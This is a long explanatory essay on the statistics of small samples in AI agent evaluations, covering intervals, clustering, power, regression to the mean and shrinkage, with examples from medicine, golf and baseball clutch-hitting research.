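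*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines how much these problems matter for tests of AI models. The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent cases roughly follows a bell curve. The paper notes that newer tests are often small because expert questions are expensive to write. On one 20-question test of tool use, the textbook intervals for real models extended beyond 100% or had zero width.

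Nobody knows a real model's true success rate, so the study used simulated results. It drew 100 true rates at random between 0 and 1. For each one, it generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 sets in all. It then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of the expected 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also performed poorly in small samples.

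Wilson's interval did well, as did a simple Bayesian method that starts by treating all true rates as equally likely and then updates on the results. For 34 successes and 6 failures, this gives the Beta(35, 7) distribution. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 70.8% to 92.8%, almost the same as Wilson's interval.

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated the gap between two rates, using two models that answered separate questions. When samples were small, the textbook interval for the difference again contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. They recommend drawing many random values from the Bayesian curve for each rate, subtracting them in pairs and taking the middle 95% of the differences. For the agent, this gives a gap between about −24 and −2 points. Unlike the textbook interval, this range excludes zero, which agrees with the binomial table. But it is so wide that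 the firm has learned little about the size of the gap. A true gap of 2 points might not justify any change, while one of 24 points would be a reason to take the agent off serious requests immediately.

A common objection to Bayesian methods is that the starting assumption is arbitrary. A uniform assumption, for example, treats a success rate of 3% as just as likely as one of 93%, which few people would believe of a commercial agent. Bowyer and colleagues tested this by generating true rates from narrower ranges while keeping the uniform assumption in the analysis. The Bayesian intervals were sometimes wider than necessary, though less so as data accumulated, and their coverage was generally at least as good as that of the textbook intervals.

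### When nothing has gone wrong

An agent with a true failure rate of 5% will handle 40 cases without a failure about 13% of the time. So if the agent had handled all 40 serious requests correctly, chance alone could explain its measured gap of +5 points, though the firm might conclude that the agent is especially dependable on them.

The probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. The highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability is 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately

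upper limit = 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule of three. For 40 cases it gives 7.5%, and the exact solution is 7.2%. A perfect record in 40 serious requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate somewhat worse than the routine 5%. The firm would need 59 clean cases to put the limit below 5%, about 300 to put it below 1% and about 3,000 to put it below 0.1%.

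*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death or complication. It advises using the rule for samples of more than 30. Drug regulators also rely on the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, explains that it gives the upper limit on the rate of a side effect that no trial patient has experienced, and that analysts can apply it to subgroups such as an age group. If 3,000 patients take a drug without a certain side effect and 100 of them are over 80, the limit is 0.1% for all patients but 3% for those over 80. High-stakes cases are also a subgroup, so a long record without failures on routine requests lowers their limit only if the analyst assumes that the two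 failure rates are related.

The limit is an upper bound on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. Forty cases without a failure don't rule out a 7% failure rate, but they don't make it likely either. The same review warns that treating the limit as an estimate can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is.

### Ten responses are not ten cases

All of these calculations assume that the cases are independent. Testers of AI models often break this assumption, because writing a good high-stakes scenario takes far more work than collecting another response to it. A tester might write four base scenarios, collect ten responses to each and report 40 results. If one scenario contains a trap that the model nearly always falls into, nearly all ten responses to it will repeat the same failure.

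The extent of the repetition depends on the intracluster correlation, ρ. As *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* defines it for medical trials, it is the share of the total variation in results that lies between clusters. Here a cluster is one base scenario with all its responses. If ρ is 0, responses to one scenario are no more alike than responses to different scenarios. If ρ is 1, each scenario always produces the same result. With m responses per scenario,

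design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of responses / design effect

If ρ is 0.5, the design effect for ten responses per scenario is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the 40 responses contain about as much information as seven independent cases. The standard error of an 85% success rate is then 13.2 percentage points instead of 5.6. Correlation weakens the evidence from a clean record even more. If ρ were 1, 40 clean responses to four scenarios would amount to four clean cases, which are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%.

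Miller measured the effect on real tests. MGSM has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, for a total of 2,500. The correct standard error was 1.9 times the naive one, so the 2,500 results gave only as much precision as roughly 700 independent questions. On DROP, which has many questions about each passage, the ratio was about 3. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites the threefold figure for repeated sampling of a single item. Miller measured it on different questions about a shared passage, so the ratio for repeated responses could be larger or smaller. A tester can estimate ρ directly by running each scenario several times.

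Extra responses do help somewhat. If the tester writes 40 base scenarios and ρ is still 0.5, one response to each gives a standard error of 5.6 points, and ten responses to each reduce it to 4.2. An unlimited number would reduce it only to 4.0, because the differences between scenarios remain. Miller works through a similar case in which question difficulty is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Compared with one response per question, two remove a third of the variance (the squared standard error) and six remove five-ninths, but no number can remove more than two-thirds. Miller advises averaging the responses to each question first, then calculating the standard error from those averages.

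Turning down the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its responses are, does not help either. The ten responses to a scenario would become nearly identical, which would push ρ towards 1. Miller also notes that the change alters the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

Repeated runs can make a result look more certain than it is. In *From tests to effect sizes*, Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos (2025) gave four language models the same reading questions in several languages and sampled five answers to each. A model's score typically moved by less than a point between runs in the same language, but its scores across languages had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points, depending on the model. Rerunning the test in one language would therefore have revealed little about scores in the others. Similarly, a high-stakes score that barely changes over ten runs of the same scenarios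 might change a great deal with new ones.

The usual correction for clustering is unreliable in small samples. Bowyer and colleagues simulated clustered questions and found that textbook intervals with clustered standard errors contained the true rate too rarely. Of the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster gave intervals with the right coverage at every sample size.

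Records from real use can be clustered too. If all six of the agent's failures involved the same badly designed refund form, the firm would have evidence of one problem that occurred six times. The 1.4% probability would no longer apply, because it assumes the six failures were independent.

### How many serious cases are enough

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap of a given size. Suppose the firm treats six or more failures in 40 as evidence of a gap. If the true gap is 10 points, the agent will fail that often only 57% of the time. If the true gap is 5 points, it will fail that often 21% of the time, and the firm will overestimate the gap whenever it detects one, because six failures correspond to a measured gap of 10 points.

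Analysts commonly aim for a power of 80%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no gap. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, covers the equivalent problem in manufacturing, where an engineer checks a process against a required rate of defects. With the normal approximation it uses, the number of cases is

n = {[1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))] / gap}²

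where p₀ is the known routine rate and p₁ is the true high-stakes rate. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this is [(1.96 × 0.218 + 0.84 × 0.3) / 0.05]², or about 185. The table gives the results for three gaps from a routine rate of 95%. The third column is for a tester who has no long routine record and measures both rates on equal numbers of cases. The last column returns to a known routine rate and assumes ten responses per scenario and a ρ of 0.5.

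| True gap | High-stakes cases, routine rate known | High-stakes cases, with as many routine cases | Base scenarios with ten responses each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,031 | 2,213 | 567 |
| 5 points | 185 | 435 | 102 |
| 10 points | 53 | 141 | 30 |

The smallest numbers are somewhat too low because the normal approximation is rough when only a few failures are likely. An exact binomial calculation gives 67 cases instead of 53.

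Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it, so most collections of high-stakes cases are too small to detect small gaps. Because only about 2% of the firm's requests are serious, it would have to wait for about 9,400 requests to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap, and more than 52,000 for a 2-point gap.

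## Why do the largest gaps shrink when they are measured again?

Waiting for more serious requests would give the firm a better estimate of its agent's gap. The estimate would probably also be smaller. An analyst who picks out an extreme measurement and repeats it usually gets something less extreme, because every measurement has two parts:

measured gap = true gap + noise

A measured gap can be large because the true gap is large, because noise increased it, or both. The largest measured gaps usually have both causes. In a second test the true gap is the same, but the noise is new and averages zero, so the measured gap is usually smaller.

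In a hypothetical set of nine agents, three have a true gap of −5 points, three have no gap and three have a gap of +5. In the first test, noise lowers the measured gap by 5 points for one agent in each group, raises it by 5 for another and leaves the third unchanged.

| Measured gap | True gaps of the agents with this result | Their average in a second test |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −5 | −5 |
| −5 | −5 and 0 | −2.5 |
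| 0 | −5, 0 and +5 | 0 |
| +5 | 0 and +5 | +2.5 |
| +10 | +5 | +5 |

On average, each gap halves when measured again, an effect called regression to the mean. The agent at −10 really is among the worst three, but bad luck also widened its measured gap.

### A return to average is not a change

The agent at −10 did not necessarily improve between the tests. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* describes how the same effect in exam marks can be mistaken for a real change. A student with an extremely high midterm score will on average get a less extreme score in the final, without having become any less able. *Implementation Science Workshop* mentions the "*Sports Illustrated* cover jinx", the belief that appearing on the magazine's cover ruins an athlete's form. Athletes get on the cover after exceptional runs, which tend to end anyway.

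The second set of results is about as spread out as the first, because other agents have extreme luck the second time. If the agents were converging on the average, the spread would shrink. Agents that measure −10 in the second test will on average have measured −5 in the first, so an analyst who read the results in reverse order would see the same "improvement".

Francis Galton discovered the effect in the nineteenth century. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* recounts his finding that tall parents had children who were shorter than themselves on average, while short parents had taller ones. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* gives an example in which parents and children have the same average height, the standard deviation is 2 inches for parents and 2.8 for children, and the correlation is 0.5. Parents who are 2 inches above average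 have children who are expected to be only 1.4 inches above it. Yet the children's heights vary more than the parents', so the population is not becoming more uniform.

### How much of a measured gap to believe

The nine agents' gaps halved because their true gaps and the noise varied equally. In general, let τ be the standard deviation of true gaps among comparable agents, and let s be the standard error of a measured gap. If the noise is unrelated to the true gaps, the variances add up, and measured gaps have a variance of τ² + s². The share that comes from true gaps is

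reliability = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The same fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting true gaps from measured ones, because noise adds to the variance of the measured gaps but not to their covariance with the true gaps, which is just τ². The prediction is

shrunken estimate = group average + reliability × (measured gap − group average)

*Learning Across Experiments and Time* (2025) gives this formula for online experiments, in which a company compares versions of a product.

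The firm's agent has a measured gap of −10 points with a standard error of about 5.7. Suppose comparable agents have an average gap of zero. If τ is 3 points, the reliability is 9 / (9 + 32), or 0.22, and the estimate shrinks to about −2.2 points. If τ is 10 points, the reliability is 0.76 and the estimate is about −7.6. Assuming true gaps follow a bell curve, the chance that this agent's true gap is not negative is about 20% when τ is 3 points and 6% when it is 10.

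These two conclusions come from the same 40 requests and differ only because they use different values of τ. τ measures how much agents differ, so it can't be estimated from one agent's requests. An analyst who has measured many agents can estimate τ² by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured gaps. For instance, if the measured gaps have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, their variance is about 41. Subtracting the noise variance of 32 leaves a τ² of about 9, so τ is about 3.

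But a variance calculated from only ten agents is typically off by almost half its value. Here the typical error is about 19, twice the τ² the analyst is trying to estimate. With ten agents, the analyst therefore can't distinguish a τ of 3 from a τ of zero, but could probably detect a τ of 10. With 100 agents, the typical error falls to about 6. Baseball analysts can estimate τ much better than anyone testing AI agents because they have thousands of player-seasons.

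### Why subtraction removes the signal

A gap can be unreliable even if both of the scores behind it are reliable. For two scores that vary equally, *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the classical formula

reliability of the difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2c) / (2 − 2c)

where r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores and c is the correlation between them. Suppose a tester has given many models a long routine test and a long high-stakes test. Both have a reliability of 0.9, and the scores have a correlation of 0.85. The reliability of the gap is (1.8 − 1.7) / (2 − 1.7), or only 0.33.

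Suppose each test score has a variance of 100, of which 90 is true skill and 10 is noise. If true skill on the two tests has a covariance of 85, most of it cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other, and the true gaps have a variance of only 90 + 90 − 2 × 85 = 10. The noise in the two tests is independent, so its variances add up to 20. Two-thirds of the variance in the measured gaps is therefore noise.

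Experimental psychologists have run into this problem repeatedly. *The reliability paradox* explains that they subtract a baseline to remove differences between people, which leaves a larger share of error in what remains. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a printed word that may spell out a different colour, and researchers subtract their response times in an easier condition from their times in this one. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of .91 to .93 for the average response times, but only .02 to .25 for the differences between those averages. The lower range also covers residuals from a fitted line, so replacing subtraction with Cramer's method did not solve the problem.

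The gap does not always lose so much reliability. If the correlation between the two tests in the example were 0.5 instead of 0.85, the gap would have a reliability of 0.8. *The reliability paradox* also found exceptions among tasks scored by errors. People made so few errors in the easy condition that their scores there barely varied, so the difference mostly reflected errors in the hard condition. The same could happen with AI models. If all of them handle 98% or 99% of routine cases correctly but between 70% and 95% of serious ones, ranking them by gap is almost the same as ranking them by success in serious cases.

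Low reliability does not always mean that the test is bad. *Beyond classical metrics* explains that even a perfect measure of change has a reliability near zero, or an undefined one, if everyone changes by the same amount.

### Picking the worst of many

Suppose a tester measures 12 models in 12 contexts, such as medicine and lending, and no model has a true gap in any of them. The most negative of the 144 measured gaps will be, on average, about 2.6 standard errors below zero. If the standard error is 5 points, that is a gap of −13 points produced by chance alone. A reader who sees only that result and its confidence interval will probably think the tester has found a real gap.

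If the firm had tested its agent in just 12 unrelated contexts and reported only the worst, the probability of finding six or more failures by luck would have been about 16% (1 − 0.986¹²) instead of 1.4%.

The same selection inflates the top scores on AI leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) randomly split the tasks in each of 14 benchmarks into two halves, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other, and repeated this 200 times for each benchmark. The top-ranked model's score dropped by about 2.4 percentage points on average. The scores of low-ranked models tend to be too low, because bad luck contributed to their low rank.

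A full benchmark has twice as many tasks as either half, so its leader's score is less inflated. Xu and colleagues estimate the inflation by drawing random subsets of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models on each. They average how far each winner's subset score exceeds its full-benchmark score, then scale that average down to match the full number of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% by 0.9 points. Seven of the 13 record-breaking improvements on that benchmark in 2025 were smaller than this. On a LiveBench test with 50 tasks, the correction lowered the leader's score by 3.9 points. Halving the inflation takes roughly four times as many tasks, so if each gap in a list depends on 40 serious cases, the most extreme gaps should be considerably exaggerated.

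### The retest trap

Developers work on whatever looks worst, so they can easily mistake regression to the mean for progress. Suppose a model's true success rate is 90% in each of 12 contexts, and a developer tests it on 40 serious cases in each. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 82%. The developer rewrites the model's instructions for that context and tests it on 40 new cases. Even if the rewrite had no effect, the expected result is 90%, which would look like an improvement of about eight points.

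The remedy is to run the old version on the same new cases. If it also scores about 90%, the rewrite made no difference. This comparison is much easier with software than with people, because the old version can still be run. The cases must be new because the original 40 may have included some unusually hard scenarios. Those would lower the old version's score again, and a rewrite tailored to them would look better than it is.

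A programme in Camden, New Jersey, gave extra support to patients who were often in hospital. Finkelstein (2020), in *Hospital spending and 'regression to the mean'*, recalls that the *New Yorker* had profiled the programme and that its founder had won a MacArthur "genius grant". Finkelstein's team randomly assigned eligible patients to the programme or to usual care. *Health Care Hotspotting* reports that comparing the treated patients' admissions in the six months before and after enrolment suggested a fall of 38 percentage points, but admissions fell similarly among the patients in usual care. Within 180 days, 62.3% of the treated patients and 61.7% of those in usual care were back in hospital. The patients had all joined the trial when their hospital use was unusually heavy, and for many of them it would have fallen without the programme.

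A similar pattern appears when developers update AI models. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) gave 2,000 exam questions to two versions of the Llama model, ten times each, and looked for changes larger than the noise. The analysis left out questions that both versions always got right or always got wrong. Among the remaining questions that the old version answered correctly at most 20% of the time, 163 improved and none got worse. Among those it answered correctly at least 80% of the time, 105 got worse and none improved. A developer who rechecked only the old version's failures would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Across all the questions, 321 improved and 270 got worse, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points.

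Noise in the ten answers can't explain most of this, since each version's scores had a reliability of about .97. The update did change which questions the model could answer. Regression to the mean occurs whenever two sets of scores are imperfectly correlated, whether because of noise or because of real changes that have little to do with the starting score. Floors and ceilings add to it, because the score on a question the model always gets wrong can rise but not fall. Running the old version twice would therefore not have exposed the problem here. The developer would also have to check the questions the old version got right.

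### Letting the group set the amount of shrinkage

Shrinkage requires a value for τ, which the empirical Bayes method estimates from the whole group of results. The best-known demonstration, *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975), uses the batting averages of 18 baseball players after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages for the rest of the season.

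Efron and Morris first converted the averages to a scale on which chance gives each one a variance of about 1. If all 18 players had been equally good, the squared distances of their results from the mean would have added up to about 17. The actual sum was about 19, so the results varied only slightly more than they would have by chance. The estimated reliability was 1 − 15/19, or 0.21. (The 15 replaces 17 to correct for the bias from dividing by an uncertain number.) They therefore moved each player's estimate about four-fifths of the way from his own average to the group's average of .265.

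| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roberto Clemente | .400 | .290 | .346 |
| Frank Robinson | .378 | .286 | .298 |
| Max Alvis | .156 | .239 | .200 |
| Thurman Munson | .178 | .244 | .316 |

The shrunken estimates were closer to the truth than the separate averages for 15 of the 18 players, and their total squared error was less than a third as large (5.01 against 17.56). Efron and Morris (1977) explain that with three or more players, shrinkage is expected to predict better overall than the separate averages, whatever the players' true abilities. *Shrinkage Estimators in Online Experiments* (2019) found that about ten groups were enough to get nearly all of the gain.

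The guarantee covers the total error across players, so shrinkage can still make individual estimates worse. It did so for three players, including Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included as an unusually good hitter to make the test harder. They also tried a rule that stops any estimate from moving more than about two-thirds of a standard error. It put Clemente at .351, very close to his later .346, but it left Munson at .218, further from his later .316 than full shrinkage did. Clemente's earlier seasons justified an exception for him, but no one could have told from the 45 at-bats alone which of the two extremes was real. Shrinkage would likewise tend to underestimate an AI agent's gap if the true gap were exceptionally bad, so whether a firm should rely on the shrunken figure depends on how much harm an underestimate could do.

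When sample sizes differ, shrinkage can also change the ranking. Efron and Morris applied it to rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest measured rate was 29% above expectation, with a standard error of 30 points, and it shrank to 3.5% above. The second-highest was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, and it shrank to 19%, which made it the highest. Similarly, the least-tested AI agents will tend to be at the top and bottom of a list ranked by raw gap.

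### Why putting shrinks most

Golfers say "drive for show, putt for dough", meaning that the short shots on the green decide who wins the money. In *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise*, Brill and Wyner (2025) examined how far measured skill at each kind of shot reflects real skill. They analysed about 500,000 holes from the 2015 and 2017 seasons of the PGA Tour, the main American professional circuit. They counted each golfer's season separately and dropped seasons with fewer than 150 holes, which left 553 golfer-seasons.

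Their measure, strokes gained, compares each shot with what an average tour player would achieve from the same position. They sorted shots into drives, approach shots and putts, and fitted the same model to each. It assumes that a golfer's results vary from hole to hole around a true skill, and that true skills vary around the tour average. If σ is the standard deviation from hole to hole and N is the number of holes, then s² is σ²/N, and

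reliability = τ² / (τ² + σ²/N)

Brill and Wyner estimated τ, σ and the tour average from the data. The table gives values for some of the leading golfers, in strokes gained per hole. The last column is the shrunken value divided by the measured one. This ratio is approximately the reliability because the tour average is close to zero.

| Golfer-season and skill | Holes | Measured | Shrunken | Share kept |
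|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dustin Johnson 2017, driving | 1,062 | .108 | .107 | 99% |
| Brandon Stone 2017, driving | 216 | .168 | .137 | 82% |
| Jordan Spieth 2017, approach | 1,105 | .087 | .078 | 90% |
| Rickie Fowler 2017, putting | 1,136 | .045 | .031 | 69% |
| Cameron Smith 2015, putting | 470 | .058 | .029 | 50% |

Fowler's figure shrinks most because professional golfers differ little in putting skill compared with how much their putting results vary by chance. Sample size doesn't explain it, since Johnson, Spieth and Fowler played similar numbers of holes. The difference between a golfer at the 95th percentile of estimated skill and one at the 5th was .115 strokes per hole in driving but only .043 in putting, or 8.3 strokes against 3.1 over a 72-hole tournament. These figures somewhat understate the true differences, especially in putting, because shrunken estimates are less spread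 out than the skills they estimate.

Brill and Wyner then tested which golfers clearly differed from the average. Testing 553 golfers at the usual 5% level would flag about 28 by luck alone, so they used a procedure that limits the expected share of false discoveries. With the limit at 10%, they identified 259 golfers in driving, 72 in approach play and three in putting. Their test is stricter than an ordinary one, particularly for putting, because it divides the shrunken estimate by its remaining uncertainty. This lowers the ordinary test score by multiplying it by √reliability.

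The paper's title therefore overstates the finding a little. If the model had found no variation in putting skill, it would have shrunk Fowler's and Smith's estimates all the way to the average, but it left them with 69% and 50% of their measured advantage. Good putters do exist, but a season of putts is seldom enough to identify them. The golfers' saying is also partly true, since putting well in a tournament helps a player win it, but it is a weak predictor of who will putt well in the next one.

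### What to shrink towards

Shrinkage pulls an estimate towards the average of a group, and the analyst has to choose the group. *Scientific Misunderstanding* gives the example of a male student who may be expected to gain or lose weight, depending on whether the analyst compares him with all students or only with men. *Learning Across Experiments and Time* warns that the standard method assumes all the true effects come from one common distribution, which in practice they often don't.

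One remedy is to combine the measured average with a prediction. In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) did this to estimate language models' accuracy on narrow topics with few questions. They predicted the accuracy on each topic from features such as the model's own confidence, then combined the prediction with the measured accuracy, giving the measurement less weight when it was noisy. The combined estimates had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the measured accuracies and 20% lower than the predictions alone.

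Most of the benefit can come from the quality of the prediction. In *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, Kawano, Li and Parker (2026) estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 model on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. They could check these estimates against phi-4's results on the full set of 9,324 questions. The measured accuracies had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points, and shrinking them towards a common average barely helped. When they also used the share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly, the error fell to 6.1 points. Grouping related types of task reduced it slightly further, to 5.9.

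The choice matters most when serious cases are few. Suppose the firm learns that agents doing similar work have an average gap of −5 points rather than zero. If τ is 10, the estimate for its agent moves only from −7.6 to −8.8 points. If τ is 3, the estimate moves from −2.2 to −6.1, almost three times as large, although the agent's record hasn't changed.

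## How can a lasting difference be told from luck?

How much to shrink an observed gap depends on how much true gaps vary among performers. The oldest way to find out is to measure the same performers twice and see whether their gaps repeat.

If true gaps don't change between the two measurements, the expected correlation equals the reliability of a single measured gap, because only the true gaps are common to both. The correlation an analyst finds will typically differ from this value by about 1/√n, where n is the number of performers. More cases per performer make the expected correlation larger, and more performers make it easier to distinguish from zero. Much of the argument over clutch hitting is about whether analysts had enough hitters or enough cases per hitter.

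### Cramer's missing sign

Cramer measured how far each batter's contribution to winning exceeded what his overall hitting predicted, and compared the results for 1969 and 1970. The squared correlation (r²) between the two seasons was .038 for 60 National League players and .055 for 62 American League players. Cramer saw "not even a hint" of a relationship and concluded that timely hitting was luck.

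The figures are less clear than that. Their square roots are correlations of about .19 and .23. Squaring removes the sign, and Cramer doesn't say whether either correlation was positive. With 60 players, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about .13, so neither result is unusual on its own. If both were positive, they would combine to about .22, and luck would produce a combined figure that far from zero only about 2% of the time. About a fifth of the variation in a season's residuals would then be lasting. If the signs were opposite, the two results would nearly cancel. Cramer remarks that as many of the clutch hitters of 1969 became "unclutch" as stayed clutch, which suggests no strong positive relationship, but he gives no counts.

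### James's objection

Bill James, the best-known of baseball's statistical writers, accepted Cramer's argument for about 25 years and used the same method himself. James (2004) then argued in *Underestimating the Fog* that the method was close to useless. A gap between two statistics contains the luck in both, and a comparison of gaps from two seasons contains the luck in four. Batting averages over 100 at-bats are already very unstable. Walter Johnson, a pitcher, hit .433 one year and .194 the next. James wrote that a study that fails completely will produce random-looking data, so random-looking data can't prove that there was nothing to find. He compared the analyst to a sentry who sees no army through the fog and reports that none is there.

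James had made this mistake himself. Right-handed batters generally hit better against left-handed pitchers, and in 1988 he examined whether some had a larger advantage than others. The batters with the largest advantages in one season had no larger advantages than other batters in the next, so he concluded that the advantage was "a condition of the game" and that individual variations were luck. By 2004 he had decided that many batters do have tendencies of their own, which the persistence test had missed.

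A rough calculation supports him on Cramer's sample. Suppose a regular batter has 75 clutch at-bats and 425 others in a season and hits about .270. The standard error of the gap between his clutch average and his average in other at-bats is about .056, or 56 points (a point is .001 of batting average). If true gaps had a spread of 15 points, the expected correlation between seasons would be only .07, while chance alone typically produces about .09 among 122 players. Cramer could easily have missed a skill of that size. But the objection doesn't apply to every sample, because with enough players even a correlation that noise has made small can be distinguished from zero.

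### What the test could have found

Phil Birnbaum argued in *Clutch Hitting and the Cramer Test* (2008), a reply first circulated in 2005, that a null result is informative if the test would probably have found an effect of the size in question. He used a simpler measure than Cramer's, clutch batting average minus other batting average, for 137 players with at least 50 clutch at-bats in both 1974 and 1975. The correlation between the two seasons was .0155. He repeated the test for 14 pairs of seasons between 1974 and 1990, and none gave a significant positive result. One was significantly negative, which he attributed to noise.

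Birnbaum used a simulation to learn what the test could detect. He gave each of the 137 players an invented true gap from a bell curve with a known spread, simulated their hits and ran the test on the results. The table's third column gives the number of simulated seasons in which he found a significant correlation. The second and fourth columns are calculations for batters with 75 clutch at-bats and 425 other at-bats. The fourth applies to all of his seasons combined, which gave 2,057 pairs.

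| Spread of true gaps | Expected correlation | Single seasons with a significant result | Chance of detection with 2,057 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| .030 | .23 | 11 of 14 | over 99% |
| .020 | .11 | 12 of 28 | over 99% |
| .015 | .07 | 11 of 56 | 87% |
| .010 | .03 | 5 of 56 | 29% |
| .0075 | .02 | a couple | 13% |

Birnbaum also simulated the combined test, which detected a spread of .015 almost every time but a spread of .010 in only three of 19 attempts. On the real data, the combined result had a significance level of .52, almost exactly what luck alone would produce. This corresponds to a correlation of about .014. If the correlation was positive, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −.03 to +.06, and the upper end implies a spread of about 14 points.

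Birnbaum's main conclusion, that the spread is almost certainly below 15 points, is therefore sound. He adds that it is probably below 10, but his evidence for this is weak, because his test would usually miss a spread of 10 points. He also found a positive correlation in 12 of the 14 pairs of seasons, which he could not explain. A fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 14 tosses only 0.6% of the time. The pattern may reflect a small lasting difference, though he noticed it only after seeing the results.

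### A skill that few players have

James (2008), in *Mapping the Fog*, replied that a spread of 30 points was absurdly large, because overall batting averages had a spread of only about 28 points among regular players from 2000 to 2004. Besides, people who believe in clutch hitters think that only a few players have a large gap.

James therefore invented a league of 100 batters in which 80 had no real gap and the other 20 had gaps anywhere between −50 and +50 points. Each batter had 150 clutch at-bats and 450 others per season. James simulated two seasons and counted a batter as consistent if his gap had the same sign in both. Luck alone would make 50% of batters consistent. In the simulation, 62% of the batters with real gaps were consistent, but only 52% of the whole league were. Someone testing 100 such players would have a 35% chance of finding 50 or fewer consistent ones, and so of seeing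 no sign of the skill James had built in.

In *Response to "Mapping the Fog"* (2008), Birnbaum blamed James's way of counting. It uses only the signs of the differences, so a batter who is one point better in both seasons counts as much as one who is 50 points better in both. Birnbaum ran his own test on James's imaginary distribution and got a significant positive result in 11 of 56 simulated seasons, when luck would produce one or two. He concluded that the test works and that any real clutch skill must be smaller than the skill in James's distribution.

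Birnbaum was right about the test, but his 14 separate seasons are weaker evidence about the size of the skill than he suggests. If the test has an 11 in 56 chance of detecting the skill in one season, it will fail 14 times in a row about 5% of the time. But Birnbaum suspected that the 11 was a fluke, and if the true chance is nearer six in 56, 14 failures in a row would happen about 20% of the time. The combined test doesn't depend on that figure. With a skill like the one in James's league, it would give a result as close to zero as Birnbaum's only about one time in 20.

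James also argued from the example of Stan Musial, one of the game's great hitters. If an analyst split Musial's 1948 season into 61 stretches of ten at-bats, no single stretch would prove that he was better than average. By Birnbaum's logic, James wrote, those 61 failed tests would be overwhelming evidence that he was no better than average. This is a good reason not to count each failed test as evidence of no effect. But an analyst can solve the problem by combining the 61 stretches, as Birnbaum did with his seasons.

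Combining seasons helps much less if the skill is very rare. Suppose one batter in 100 has a true gap of 50 points and the rest have none. The spread across the group is only 5 points, and the expected correlation is below .01. A persistence test can set an upper limit on how much performers vary as a group, but it can't rule out a few exceptional individuals. By the end of the exchange, both men said they didn't know whether clutch hitting exists.

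### Larger samples

In *Clutch Hitting Revisited*, Cramer and Pete Palmer used fifty years of play-by-play records to compare consecutive seasons for 895 batters. They found an r² of .002 for clutch residuals and .43 for OPS, a common measure of overall hitting. These correspond to correlations of about .04 and .66. Cramer and Palmer call the clutch figure inconsequential, and for judging an individual batter it is. But each batter had at least 3,000 plate appearances, so there were probably several thousand pairs of seasons. With 3,000 pairs, chance typically produces a correlation of about .018, less than half of what they found. The clutch correlation may therefore reflect a small lasting difference, unless it was negative (they don't give its sign).

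Cramer and Palmer also compared the spread of batters' career clutch scores with several estimates of the spread luck would produce, and found no excess. But those estimates agreed only to within about 10%. If the actual scores were 10% more spread out than luck alone would make them, real differences between batters would account for about 17% of the variance in scores. The comparison could therefore have missed a modest clutch skill.

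Other persistence tests found similarly small correlations. David Grabiner's early study, as quoted by the baseball analysis site Baseball Prospectus, found a correlation of .01 with a standard error of .07. Carleton (2014), also in Baseball Prospectus, reported .074 for the usual clutch statistic. Like Birnbaum's combined result, these are compatible with a true correlation of about .04.

In Baseball Prospectus (2018), Palmer and Rob Mains searched 8,963 player-seasons and found 120 batters with at least one season in the top 5% for clutch hitting and at least one in the bottom 5%. David Ortiz, who has perhaps the greatest clutch reputation of his generation, was 2.66 standard deviations above expectation in 2005 and 2.25 below it in 2007. Palmer and Mains point out that ordinary skills don't behave like this. Rod Carew, for example, finished in the top 5% for batting average 11 times, and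 nobody would have expected him to hit .225 in between. The astrophysicist Meredith Wills later asked whether the conclusions would hold without the best hitters, who find it harder to exceed their own high standard under pressure. Mains removed the best and worst hitting seasons and still found 76 batters at both extremes.

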